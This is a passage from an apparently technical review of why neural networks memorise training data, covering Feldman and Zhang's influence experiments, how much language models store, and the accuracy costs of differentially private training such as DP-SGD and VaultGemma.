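Nobody can list the subpopulations of real photographs or text, so we can't directly check whether Feldman's long-tail theorem applies to them. But if rare subpopulations are why networks memorise, networks should memorise many training labels, and many of those labels should each raise accuracy on a few similar test examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for both effects in the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet.

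### Thousands of networks on random subsets

The definition of label memorisation compares training with and without one example. Estimating this difference directly for each of 50,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per estimate, would take about 5 million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 per cent of the training images, and used the same networks to score every image. About 2,800 networks trained on a given image, and about 1,200 did not. The image's memorisation score is the share of networks trained on it that label it correctly, minus the share of the other networks that do.

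The same networks reveal how much training image i helps with test image j:

influence of i on j = Pr[j labelled correctly, i in the subset] − Pr[j labelled correctly, i not in the subset].

Feldman and Zhang's error bound implies that these estimates are typically within 0.035 of the true value for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, and within 0.05 for ImageNet, for which they trained 2,000 networks. The scores apply to training sets 30 per cent smaller than the full ones. They are probably a little too high for the full sets, because a full set contains more images similar to any given one.

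Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training images memorised | small | 36% (score above 0.25) | about 32% (score of 0.3 or more) |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
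| Test images in these pairs | 33 (0.3%) | 888 (8.9%) | 1,462 (2.9%) |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The low numbers for MNIST fit the theory, because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. The selection of pairs is fairly stable. Two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 networks produced 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, with about 82 per cent in common.

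### What the memorised images contribute

Removing the memorised 32 per cent of ImageNet images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the comparison is imperfect because the random selection also includes about a third of the memorised images, and some memorised images are mislabelled and don't help accuracy.

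In a narrower test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed only the training images in high-influence pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72 to 45 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. So for these images, the network treats a training photograph and a similar new one alike, as Feldman's theorem requires.

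The pairs also give a rough estimate of tau_1, the expected frequency of a singleton's subpopulation. Dividing the number of pairs by the number of memorised images and by the size of the test set gives about 0.2/n for CIFAR-100 and 0.07/n for ImageNet, where n is the size of a training subset, compared with 0.47/n in Feldman's Zipf example. The estimates are probably too low, because they leave out influences below 0.15 and because some memorised images are not singletons. Even so, they suggest that memorising a typical ImageNet label is worth much less than the Zipf example implies. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that networks tend to memorise all examples from the tail, though some of these have no significant effect on any test example. This is consistent with the theory.

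Matched pairs can miss some benefits of memorisation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) repeated Feldman and Zhang's analysis on text and found that the training examples with the highest memorisation scores tend to be atypical, at least in classifying sentiment and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

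### Near-duplicate photographs

The pairs may instead exist because the test set contains copies of training images. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found duplicates in the training set for 3.3 per cent of CIFAR-10's test images and 10 per cent of CIFAR-100's. When they replaced these images with new ones, performance fell by a relative 9 to 14 per cent. This must be a rise in the error rate, although they call it a drop in accuracy, because replacing 3.3 per cent of the images cannot lower accuracy by more than 3.3 points. Feldman and Zhang's network had an error rate of 24 per cent, so the same relative rise would be 2 to 3 points, about as much accuracy as they lost by removing the influential training images.

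Duplicates could therefore account for much of the CIFAR-100 result, but the similar totals do not prove that the same images are responsible. Feldman and Zhang had noticed that influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs of one scene taken together. More than 80 per cent of the influences were lower, and most of those came from pairs that looked very similar but were not from the same set of photographs. Duplicates are also less of a problem in ImageNet. A near-duplicate behaves like a second member of a rare subpopulation, but a classifier in use would rarely be given one, so the benefit of memorisation is partly an artefact of how the dataset's creators collected the images.

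### Keeping the image but memorising less

Removing a training image shows whether the image is useful. Feldman proved a stronger claim, that a learner which keeps the image does worse if it doesn't fit the image's label. Testing this claim requires suppressing memorisation while keeping the training data unchanged.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image a second, random label and added an output layer that tries to predict it from the network's internal representation. The layer can succeed only if the representation identifies individual images. On ImageNet, it correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels by the end of training. They then penalised the rest of the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. With the best penalty, ImageNet test accuracy rose by 1.5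 points to 68.5 per cent. On CIFAR-100, even small penalties lowered test accuracy. The penalties did less harm after they replaced duplicate images in that dataset, so duplicates explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

The ImageNet result shows that an ordinary network can hold more detail about individual images than it needs. It does not refute the theorem, because the penalty acts on the network's internal representation, not on how well it fits the true labels. On CIFAR-100, the penalised networks fitted their training labels as well as networks trained without the penalty.

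*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) came closer to suppressing label memorisation itself, using a training method that confines memorisation to a chosen set of neurons. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on the memorised examples from 100 to 3 per cent and narrowed the generalisation gap. But a learner that stops memorising can narrow this gap while becoming less accurate on new data, so we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the memorisation was useful.

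Networks can memorise useless labels. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) compared networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels. Their predictions on unseen images still differed substantially, depending on their random starting weights.

### An arbitrary fact as a singleton's label

Suppose that only one web page in the training data gives the year in which a village bridge opened. For a language model, any text that leads up to this year belongs to one rare subpopulation, and the year is its label. The model cannot infer it from the rest of the data, so it can supply the year later only by memorising it. The year is like a rare bird that will turn up again. The same page may also contain a random session code, which is just as unpredictable but is like an outlier, because no later text will use it.

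The analogy has two weak points. A model can often identify a string as a session code, whereas Feldman's learner cannot tell which singletons are useful. Language models also need far more than one exposure to store facts efficiently. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. A model trained on a single mention of the bridge may well not have stored the year. On such facts it performs far worse than the best possible learner, and the theorem applies only to learners that perform almost as well as the best.

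Observations of large models are consistent with this. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the details of each reference, such as its title and authors, against bibliographic databases. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of published works on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores were about 0.08 higher for topics with ten times as many published works. Within the Llama family, they were about 0.22 higher for models with ten times as many parameters.

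The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often information about any one of them appears in a model's training data. A model that answers incorrectly may also still have stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is recall.

### How much a language model can store

Morris and colleagues estimated a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models with up to 20 million parameters on random sequences. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

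Basareh and colleagues found a lower figure using random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, they searched for the narrowest network that could recall every fact after at most 40,000 exposures. For the six largest datasets, these networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. The scoring may explain part of the difference from 3.6, because Morris and colleagues also count partial information about a sequence.

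Basareh and colleagues also emphasise that the number of facts a network can hold grows exponentially with its width, the length of its internal vectors. But every new subject adds a row to the table of token vectors, which contained 99 per cent of the parameters in their largest experiment. When they counted all parameters, storage levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. This does not support their suggestion that language models may have much more capacity than earlier estimates indicated.

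On real text, most training passages leave little trace in a small model with a large training set. Morris and colleagues trained models on web text from which they had removed duplicates. As the training set grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell to the share for unseen passages, so the remaining successes came from predictable text. Membership inference also became harder. Against a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their attack scored 96 per cent when the model was trained on 19 million sequences and 55 per cent when it was trained on 171 million, where 50 per cent is chance. These results are averages, so a few unusual passages could remain exposed without changing them much.

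### What happens when storage runs short

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in the ICLR workshop paper *Cram Less to Fit More*, studied models whose training data contain more facts than the models can store. Such a model recalls fewer facts than its capacity allows, and the shortfall is larger when some facts are much more frequent than others. Ye and colleagues used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. On Wikipedia text, a model with 110 million parameters then memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training. This matched a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on all the data. Facts thus compete for space, so storing facts that nobody will ask about can displace useful ones.

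Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, work out what the best possible model does when it has too few bits to store all its facts. They consider a very large set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset is true. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1. Its loss is −ln(confidence) on a true claim and −ln(1 − confidence) on a false one.

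A model short of storage might be expected to forget some facts, or to express doubt about many claims. In Guo and Li's Theorem 4.1, the best model does neither. It gives every fact the same high confidence, gives most false claims a confidence of zero, and gives a fraction q of the false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. If the model holds b bits per fact, then

q = 2^−b.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose we have a long numbered list of random sets, each containing a fraction q of all claims. Each set contains all n facts with probability q^n, so the first one that does typically appears after about 1/q^n entries, and writing down its number takes n × log₂(1/q) bits. Anyone with the list and the number can accept all the facts, but must also accept the false claims in that set. Any method that accepts every fact needs at least log₂(1/q) bits per fact, a matching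 lower bound that Guo and Li credit to 1978 work by Carter and colleagues. They add that the best model's errors must take the same form, with false claims accepted alongside the facts.

With 2 bits per fact, the model accepts a quarter of all false claims, and with 10 bits it accepts one in a thousand. A stricter confidence threshold does not help, because the model assigns these false claims the same confidence as the facts. The model can reject more false claims if it also rejects some facts. At 2.3 bits per fact, it could accept every fact and 20 per cent of false claims, or half the facts and 1 per cent of false claims.

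Guo and Li trained small networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks were as confident in some false strings as in the true ones, although their confidence varied more than in the theorem. They used about 12 per cent more information than the minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model, on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers, the excess was 14 to 22 per cent. The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that the model has seen all of them in training, so it explains only one source of hallucination.

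Differential privacy creates a similar shortage in a model of any size, because it limits how reliably the model can distinguish a fact that appears in only one training record from a false claim.

### Text that models store without needing it

Verbatim extraction shows that language models also retain long passages. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could recover gigabytes of training text from models including Pythia, LLaMA and ChatGPT. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), this model can reproduce the entire book.

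The long-tail theorem does not explain this. A popular book probably occurs many times in the training data, in full copies and in quotations. If a developer removed one copy, the model could still reproduce the text, so the label memorisation score of each copy is close to zero. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, reports the same pattern for text generally: documents with low scores tend to be templates with many near-duplicates. Memorising famous passages helps a model predict later quotations, but it hardly needs every sentence of the book. But storing the whole book takes little of a large model's capacity. Its roughly 100,000 tokens come to a million bits even at 10 bits each, while a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 140 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter.

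*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) provides more direct evidence that some verbatim recall is unnecessary. It describes removing attention heads, the components that relate the tokens of a text to each other, from GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. When the heads were chosen by their effect on predicting Wikipedia text, removing them reduced the number of training passages that could be extracted, and the models predicted Wikipedia text as well as before or better. Removing heads at random sometimes reduced extraction further, but made the models' predictions much worse.

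However, average accuracy on Wikipedia text is a poor test of whether a model has lost rare facts. It could lose thousands of facts that each matter once in a million sentences, and the average would hardly change.

An experiment could separate useful from useless memorisation by adding three kinds of text to a training set without duplicates and showing the model each kind equally often. The first would state facts about invented people, which the test questions would cover in different words. The second would state facts of the same form about other invented people, who never appear in the test. The third would be random strings with as many unpredictable bits as the facts. Researchers would train models on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did, and then repeat the training with methods that suppress memorisation.

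If some method forgot the random strings but kept the tested facts, that would show that memorising the strings was an artefact of ordinary training. No method should be able to keep the tested facts and forget the untested ones, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them. A model that answers questions about the people it is tested on must therefore also store the details of the people it is not tested on.

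## How much accuracy does private training cost in practice?

Neural networks trained under differential privacy usually lose far more accuracy than the theorems on memorisation require. Much of the extra loss comes from DP-SGD, the standard private training method.

### How DP-SGD works

An example's gradient is a vector with one number for each weight in the network. A small step in the opposite direction reduces the network's loss on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, takes such a step and repeats. DP-SGD modifies each step:

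1. Draw a random batch, in which every training record has the same small chance of appearing.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip the gradients, which means shortening any that exceed a fixed length C to exactly C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ × C to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size B and use the result to update the weights.

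After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most C, and the noise partly hides a shift of that size. A program called a privacy accountant calculates epsilon for the whole training run from σ, the batch size, the number of steps, the number of records and delta. Choosing batches at random lowers epsilon considerably, because a step reveals nothing about records outside its batch.

### One rare passage among 13 billion

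The training settings in *VaultGemma* show how clipping and noise affect a rare passage. The model was trained for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier σ of 0.614. The training data contained nearly 13 billion sequences, so each one appeared in about four batches on average.

Suppose one sequence contains the only mention of the year in which a village bridge opened. The model predicts the year badly, so the sequence has a gradient of length 20, while a typical gradient has length 2. In ordinary training, the bridge sequence would move the weights ten times as far as a typical one. Clipping with C = 1 shortens both gradients to length 1, so both sequences move the weights equally far.

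Even if the bridge sequence's four clipped gradients all point the same way, they add up to only 4. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614 per step. Because the noise is independent at each step, its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching about 194 after 100,000 steps. If 10,000 sequences mentioned the year, their gradients would add up to about 41,000, more than 200 times the noise. About 48 sequences would be enough to match the noise. These estimates are rough because real gradients change direction during training and the steps vary in size.

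The noise also pushes the weights in every other direction. With a billion weights, the noise vector has a length of about 19,000. The clipped gradients of 1,000 sequences add up to a length of at most 1,000, so a step with that batch size would be mostly random. With 518,000 sequences, the sum can be much longer than the noise. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the noise-batch ratio, σ/B, to predict how well a private model will learn.

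### Accuracy on images

Early experiments found that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) developed five measures of how well a dataset represents each of its examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that private models had particular trouble recognising rare groups. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) trained a gender classifier with DP-SGD. The classifier was much less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and the gap was wider than without privacy. Similar effects appeared in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis. The bridge calculation suggests that this happens partly because a group needs enough members whose gradients point in similar directions to outweigh the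 noise.

Overall accuracy has improved since then. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, ordinary training exceeds 90 per cent accuracy. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reports a best result of 56.4 per cent for DP-SGD when training from scratch at epsilon = 1. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96 per cent at the same epsilon with a different algorithm, which amounts to 61 per cent fewer errors.

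ImageNet is harder, with 1,000 classes. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) reports a best private accuracy of 39.2 per cent at epsilon = 8 without pretraining. The networks that Becker and colleagues trained on ImageNet without privacy or a memorisation penalty reached 67 per cent. De and colleagues reached 83.8 per cent with privacy, at epsilon = 0.5, after pretraining on other data.

Progress on these benchmarks may not carry over to sensitive data. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) found that techniques that help on CIFAR-10 don't necessarily help on two sets of medical images, EyePACS and CheXpert. A small loss from privacy can also be misleading if the non-private baseline is weak. In one of the paper's comparisons, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a small network trained from scratch scored 67.4 at epsilon = 8 and 69.3 without privacy,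 but the best published non-private model scored 95.1.

### Why atypical images suffer more

In the data model of Zhang and colleagues, a network can classify an input by the signal common to its class or by the input's resemblance to noise vectors memorised from training examples. The signal lies in one direction, so the noise added by private training interferes with it only in that direction. A memorised noise vector is spread over as many as d directions, and the added noise interferes in all of them. In their formulas, this multiplies the damage by about √d, or about 32 in their synthetic data, where d = 1,000.

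Their theorem does not quite prove their conclusion that long-tailed inputs have larger errors. It gives only an upper limit on each error, and the input type with the higher limit does not necessarily have the higher error.

The experiments support the conclusion. On synthetic data with five classes, ordinary training aligned the network's weights about equally with the signals and with the noise vectors of training examples. DP-SGD at epsilon = 8 greatly reduced alignment with the noise vectors. The private network still classified inputs with strong signals almost perfectly, but did badly when signals were weak. The ordinary network could also classify the weak-signal inputs if the noise vectors had enough class-specific structure.

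On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues ranked test images by how much each one added to the variation within its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, while private networks were clearly less accurate on the unusual ones. The ranking is an imperfect measure of rarity, since an image can differ greatly from the class average and still have many similar images in the training set. The limit on labels cannot explain the result, because with ten classes it hardly restricts a private learner at epsilon = 8.

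### How little noise can protect a record?

Reducing σ would improve accuracy, but Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, derived a level below which strong privacy is impossible. Suppose that training makes one pass over the data in M batches, and that an attacker sees every noisy update. The record under attack shifts one update by up to 1/σ standard deviations, but the attacker does not know which one. The largest of M pure noise values is typically no more than about √(2 ln M), so a larger shift stands out. If

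σ < 1/√(2 ln M),

the attacker's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at most about

½ × (1 + 1/√(4π ln M)),

whereas for random guessing they add up to 1.

With 50,000 images in batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold for σ is 0.29. Below that threshold, the two error rates add up to at most 0.56. This bound alone implies only that epsilon is at least about 0.95, and an epsilon of 0.95 would still be a strong guarantee. But Ertan and van Dijk ran a privacy accountant at the threshold, and it gave an epsilon of at least 19.5 after one pass and 219 after 25 passes.

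The theorem covers a single pass, a worst-case record and an attacker who sees every update, not just the finished model. It applies only to DP-SGD, so it does not limit the accuracy of other private algorithms. It also does not rule out useful guarantees from DP-SGD itself. With VaultGemma's batches, the threshold for σ is about 0.22, and VaultGemma used a σ nearly three times as large.

Ertan and van Dijk also found that noise at the threshold, together with clipping, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.2 to 43.4 per cent after 25 passes over the data with batches of 128. They argue that more training cannot close this gap, but it was much smaller with 512 images per batch and slightly more noise, when accuracy fell from 79.5 to 61.9 per cent. They had chosen most of the training settings for runs without noise, and were not aiming for the best private accuracy. De and colleagues reached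 higher accuracy at epsilon = 1 than the private network trained with batches of 128 did at an epsilon of at least 219, so the low accuracy mostly reflects unsuitable training settings.

### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma*, released in 2025 with one billion parameters, was then the largest openly released language model trained privately from scratch. Google has since used differential privacy to fine-tune models with several billion parameters, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still cited VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale. No larger language model trained privately from scratch appears to have come out since VaultGemma.

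The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without privacy. The first four rows come from Google's report and give the percentage of correct answers. The last two come from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles, had it write the articles, and used another language model to check each claim against the Wikipedia versions.

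| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

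Google's developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier. VaultGemma's largest relative loss is on trivia, which depends most directly on stored facts. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 on the science articles, even though it probably trained on them and GPT-2, which was trained before they were written, did not.

Gemma 3's training data may differ from VaultGemma's, but that does not explain the gap in factual accuracy. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture as VaultGemma and scored 49.4 on AI articles and 50.3 on science articles, though it has about twice as many parameters.

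Private fine-tuning causes a similar loss of accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that were newer than its original data. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims about AI from 32.9 to 37.7 per cent. With privacy, the share rose only to 33.8 per cent at epsilon = 16 and fell to 31.6 per cent at epsilon = 8. Among the better articles, human graders also found more false claims from the private model at epsilon = 16. Yet that model often predicted the text of the science articles better on average, so a developer who checked only average prediction would have missed the loss of factual accuracy.

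### Verbatim recall after private training

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million randomly selected passages of its training data and found no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every non-private Gemma model had memorised some passages. Most of the selected passages probably occur only once or a few times in the training data, and the privacy guarantee is strongest for such passages.

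Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested harder cases in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, using 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent. In one case VaultGemma supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random.

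These results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. By the rule for groups of records, VaultGemma's stated epsilon and delta give no bound once a passage occurs in 13 sequences, because the group's delta exceeds 1. A passage that occurs five times in the Pile may occur far more often in a 13-trillion-token training set. The retest therefore shows that a private model can reproduce repeated text, as the definition allows, but it provides little evidence about text that belongs to one person and appears once.

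### The price in computing power

To plan private training, McKenna and colleagues trained language models with 4.5 to 778 million parameters, both without noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios. They then used a privacy accountant to predict the loss for other batch sizes, dataset sizes and values of epsilon.

They found that, for a given amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one. With 10^22 arithmetic operations, the private model has about 100 million parameters instead of 10 billion. The rest of the computation goes into larger batches and more steps, which help to average out the noise. VaultGemma processed 53 trillion tokens, about four passes over its data. That is 53,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for non-private training is 20. By that rule, the same computation could have trained a non-private model with about 50 billion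 parameters. Comparing VaultGemma with other models of its size therefore understates how much accuracy a developer with a fixed computing budget gives up for privacy.

More computation eventually stops improving a private model unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger epsilon. With 100 million records and epsilon = 1, McKenna and colleagues predict almost no improvement beyond about 10^20 operations. Larger batches include each record more often, so keeping the same epsilon requires a larger σ, and the noise-batch ratio stops falling. For a well-trained private model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10^23 operations.

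Poor settings can make the drawbacks of private training look even worse. Training with settings close to the best non-private ones took more than 100 times as much computation as training with the best private settings to reach the same performance.

### How much of the loss does privacy require?

The theorem on labels gives a minimum loss only when epsilon is below the logarithm of the number of equally likely labels. The table compares that range with the epsilons used in these experiments. Some labels appear in only one training record, and nothing else in the data helps to predict them. The last column gives the sharper limit on how often a private model can get such a label right when delta is zero.

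| Experiment | Epsilon | Possible labels | Theorem applies up to | Highest possible accuracy on such labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, De and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 2.3 | 23% |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 2.3 | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Ertan and van Dijk, 25 passes | at least 219 | 10 | 2.3 | 100% |
| ImageNet, best result from scratch | 8 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 75% |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 256,000 | 12.5 | 0.003% |

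On ImageNet, the private result at epsilon = 8 is about 28 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network. Feldman and Zhang lost only 3.4 points when they removed every image with a high memorisation score. A private learner at this epsilon could get three quarters of those images' labels right, so the limit on memorising labels explains roughly 1 of the 28 points. The limit on memorising whole examples might force a further loss, because a private model at epsilon = 8 can hold at most 23 excess bits per training image, but nobody has established how many bits an accurate ImageNet classifier needs.

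On CIFAR-10 at epsilon = 1, the privacy guarantee severely restricts labels, but most of DP-SGD's accuracy loss still seems avoidable. Two algorithms that satisfy the same epsilon and delta scored 56.4 and 82.96 per cent. If the better one used no outside data, the difference of more than 26 points comes from their training methods.

For language models, the clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, who trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At epsilon = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass. At epsilon = 13, it learned none, even at 60 appearances. With 50,000 equally likely answers, the definition of differential privacy would allow a model at epsilon = 13 to recall a fact from a single record 90 per cent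 of the time. The failure therefore comes from DP-SGD as they applied it. The experiment was small, with only five facts at each frequency.

McKenna and colleagues found that noise still hinders training at epsilon = 1,000, where the guarantee offers no meaningful protection against membership inference. At that epsilon, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was closer to the best ratio at epsilon = 1 than to the best ratio without privacy.

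VaultGemma's epsilon of 2 prevents it from reliably recalling an arbitrary fact that appears in only one training sequence. But this probably explains little of its low trivia score, since most trivia answers appear on many web pages, and a non-private model of its size also rarely learns a fact from one mention. The limit should matter more for larger models, which can store rarer facts when trained without privacy.

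## Can the conflict be avoided?

Better training methods can recover accuracy that DP-SGD loses unnecessarily, but they cannot exceed the limits set by the theorems. To get past those limits, a developer has to change one of the theorems' assumptions: that many subpopulations have only a few examples, that the private sample is the only source of information, that anyone may inspect the model, or that every record gets the same protection.

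### More data

If N subpopulations are equally frequent, a sample of several times N log N examples almost certainly leaves no subpopulation with only one example. Several examples then support nearly every label, so a private learner loses little accuracy by not relying on any single one.

Larger samples help less if they also bring in new subpopulations. In Feldman's comparison of three groups, collecting five times as many examples from the same subpopulations more than halves the error that limited memorisation adds. If the number of subpopulations also grows fivefold, most of that benefit disappears.

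Suppose there are infinitely many subpopulations, and the i-th has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.1. In a large sample of n examples, the share of singletons then shrinks only as n^(−1/11), and so does the share of future data that depends on them. Halving the accuracy lost to privacy would take about 2^11, or 2,048, times as much data.

### Public data

Theorem 4.8 limits a private classifier's accuracy on a label according to how well the other data predict that label. Public data can improve that prediction. For example, if a public collection contains a labelled shoebill, the classifier can learn the label without the private photograph.

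Unlabelled public photographs can help the model learn features. In the cluster task, they would show which coordinates all shoebills share, so the model could store those and discard the rest of the private example. However, the label "shoebill" would still come from a single private record, so the privacy limit on learning labels would remain.

Pretraining on public data has produced the best private results on standard benchmarks. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, report that a model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8 per cent on ImageNet at epsilon = 1. That is about as accurate as the best non-private model trained on ImageNet alone, and more than twice as accurate as a model trained privately from scratch at epsilon = 8. But they doubt that such benchmarks measure private learning, because the public and private data can overlap. Every class in CIFAR-10,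 for example, also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet can recognise a cat before it sees any "private" image.

Medical images are a harder test. The table gives results from *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* for retinal photographs (EyePACS) and chest X-rays (CheXpert), on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The second column shows the best of four standard methods that use no public data.

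| Private data | No public data | Pretrained on ImageNet | Best published non-private model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS, epsilon = 1 | 63.7 | 69.3 | 95.1 |
| EyePACS, epsilon = 8 | 67.4 | 80.8 | 95.1 |
| CheXpert, epsilon = 1 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 93.7 |
| CheXpert, epsilon = 8 | 79.7 | 82.6 | 93.7 |

Pretraining helped considerably on EyePACS at epsilon = 8 but hardly at all on CheXpert at epsilon = 1. The public data and method matter, since other researchers reached 86.3 on CheXpert at epsilon = 1 after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet. Some private data are too unlike any public data for pretraining to work well. *DP-SAPF* (2026) adapted public image generators to the medical datasets OCTMNIST and Camelyon and got poor results even without privacy noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) finds that language models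 seem to transfer better to unfamiliar private data than image models do.

A mismatch between public and private data can also affect some groups more than others. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) predicts that the loss after private fine-tuning rises as the features of the two datasets diverge. It notes that more than 45 per cent of ImageNet's data comes from the United States, and only 3 per cent from China and India.

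Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, use part of the private data to decide how heavily to weight each public dataset in pretraining. They then fine-tune privately on the remaining records. Because each record is used in only one step, the epsilons of the two steps are not added together. On chest X-rays at epsilon = 1, the method improved the score by 3.7 points over weighting all public datasets equally. On emails from the company Enron, with epsilon covering everything one person wrote, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between) fell from 19.9 to 16.8. Even the choice of public data can reveal private records. When Chen and colleagues chose the weights without adding noise, their test attack showed that epsilon was at least 5.6.

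Tramèr and colleagues' main objection is that public web data can be sensitive. People who post contact details for one purpose do not expect a model to repeat them for another, and others upload information about people without their knowledge. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so the model may still reproduce anything from pretraining. The line between public and private is also unclear. Chen and colleagues use CheXpert as public data, while *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* uses the same X-rays as private data. If a pretrained model recognises a rare case because it memorised someone's web page, the conflict remains, but it affects that person's data instead of a record in the fine-tuning set. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) therefore proposes applying differential privacy to most of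 pretraining too.

### How many public examples are enough?

*Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data* (Alon, Bassily and Moran, 2019) studies learners that must protect only part of their sample. For a class of rules with VC dimension v, a learner can come within alpha of the best rule's error using about v/alpha public examples, which need no labels, and v/alpha² private ones, ignoring logarithmic factors.

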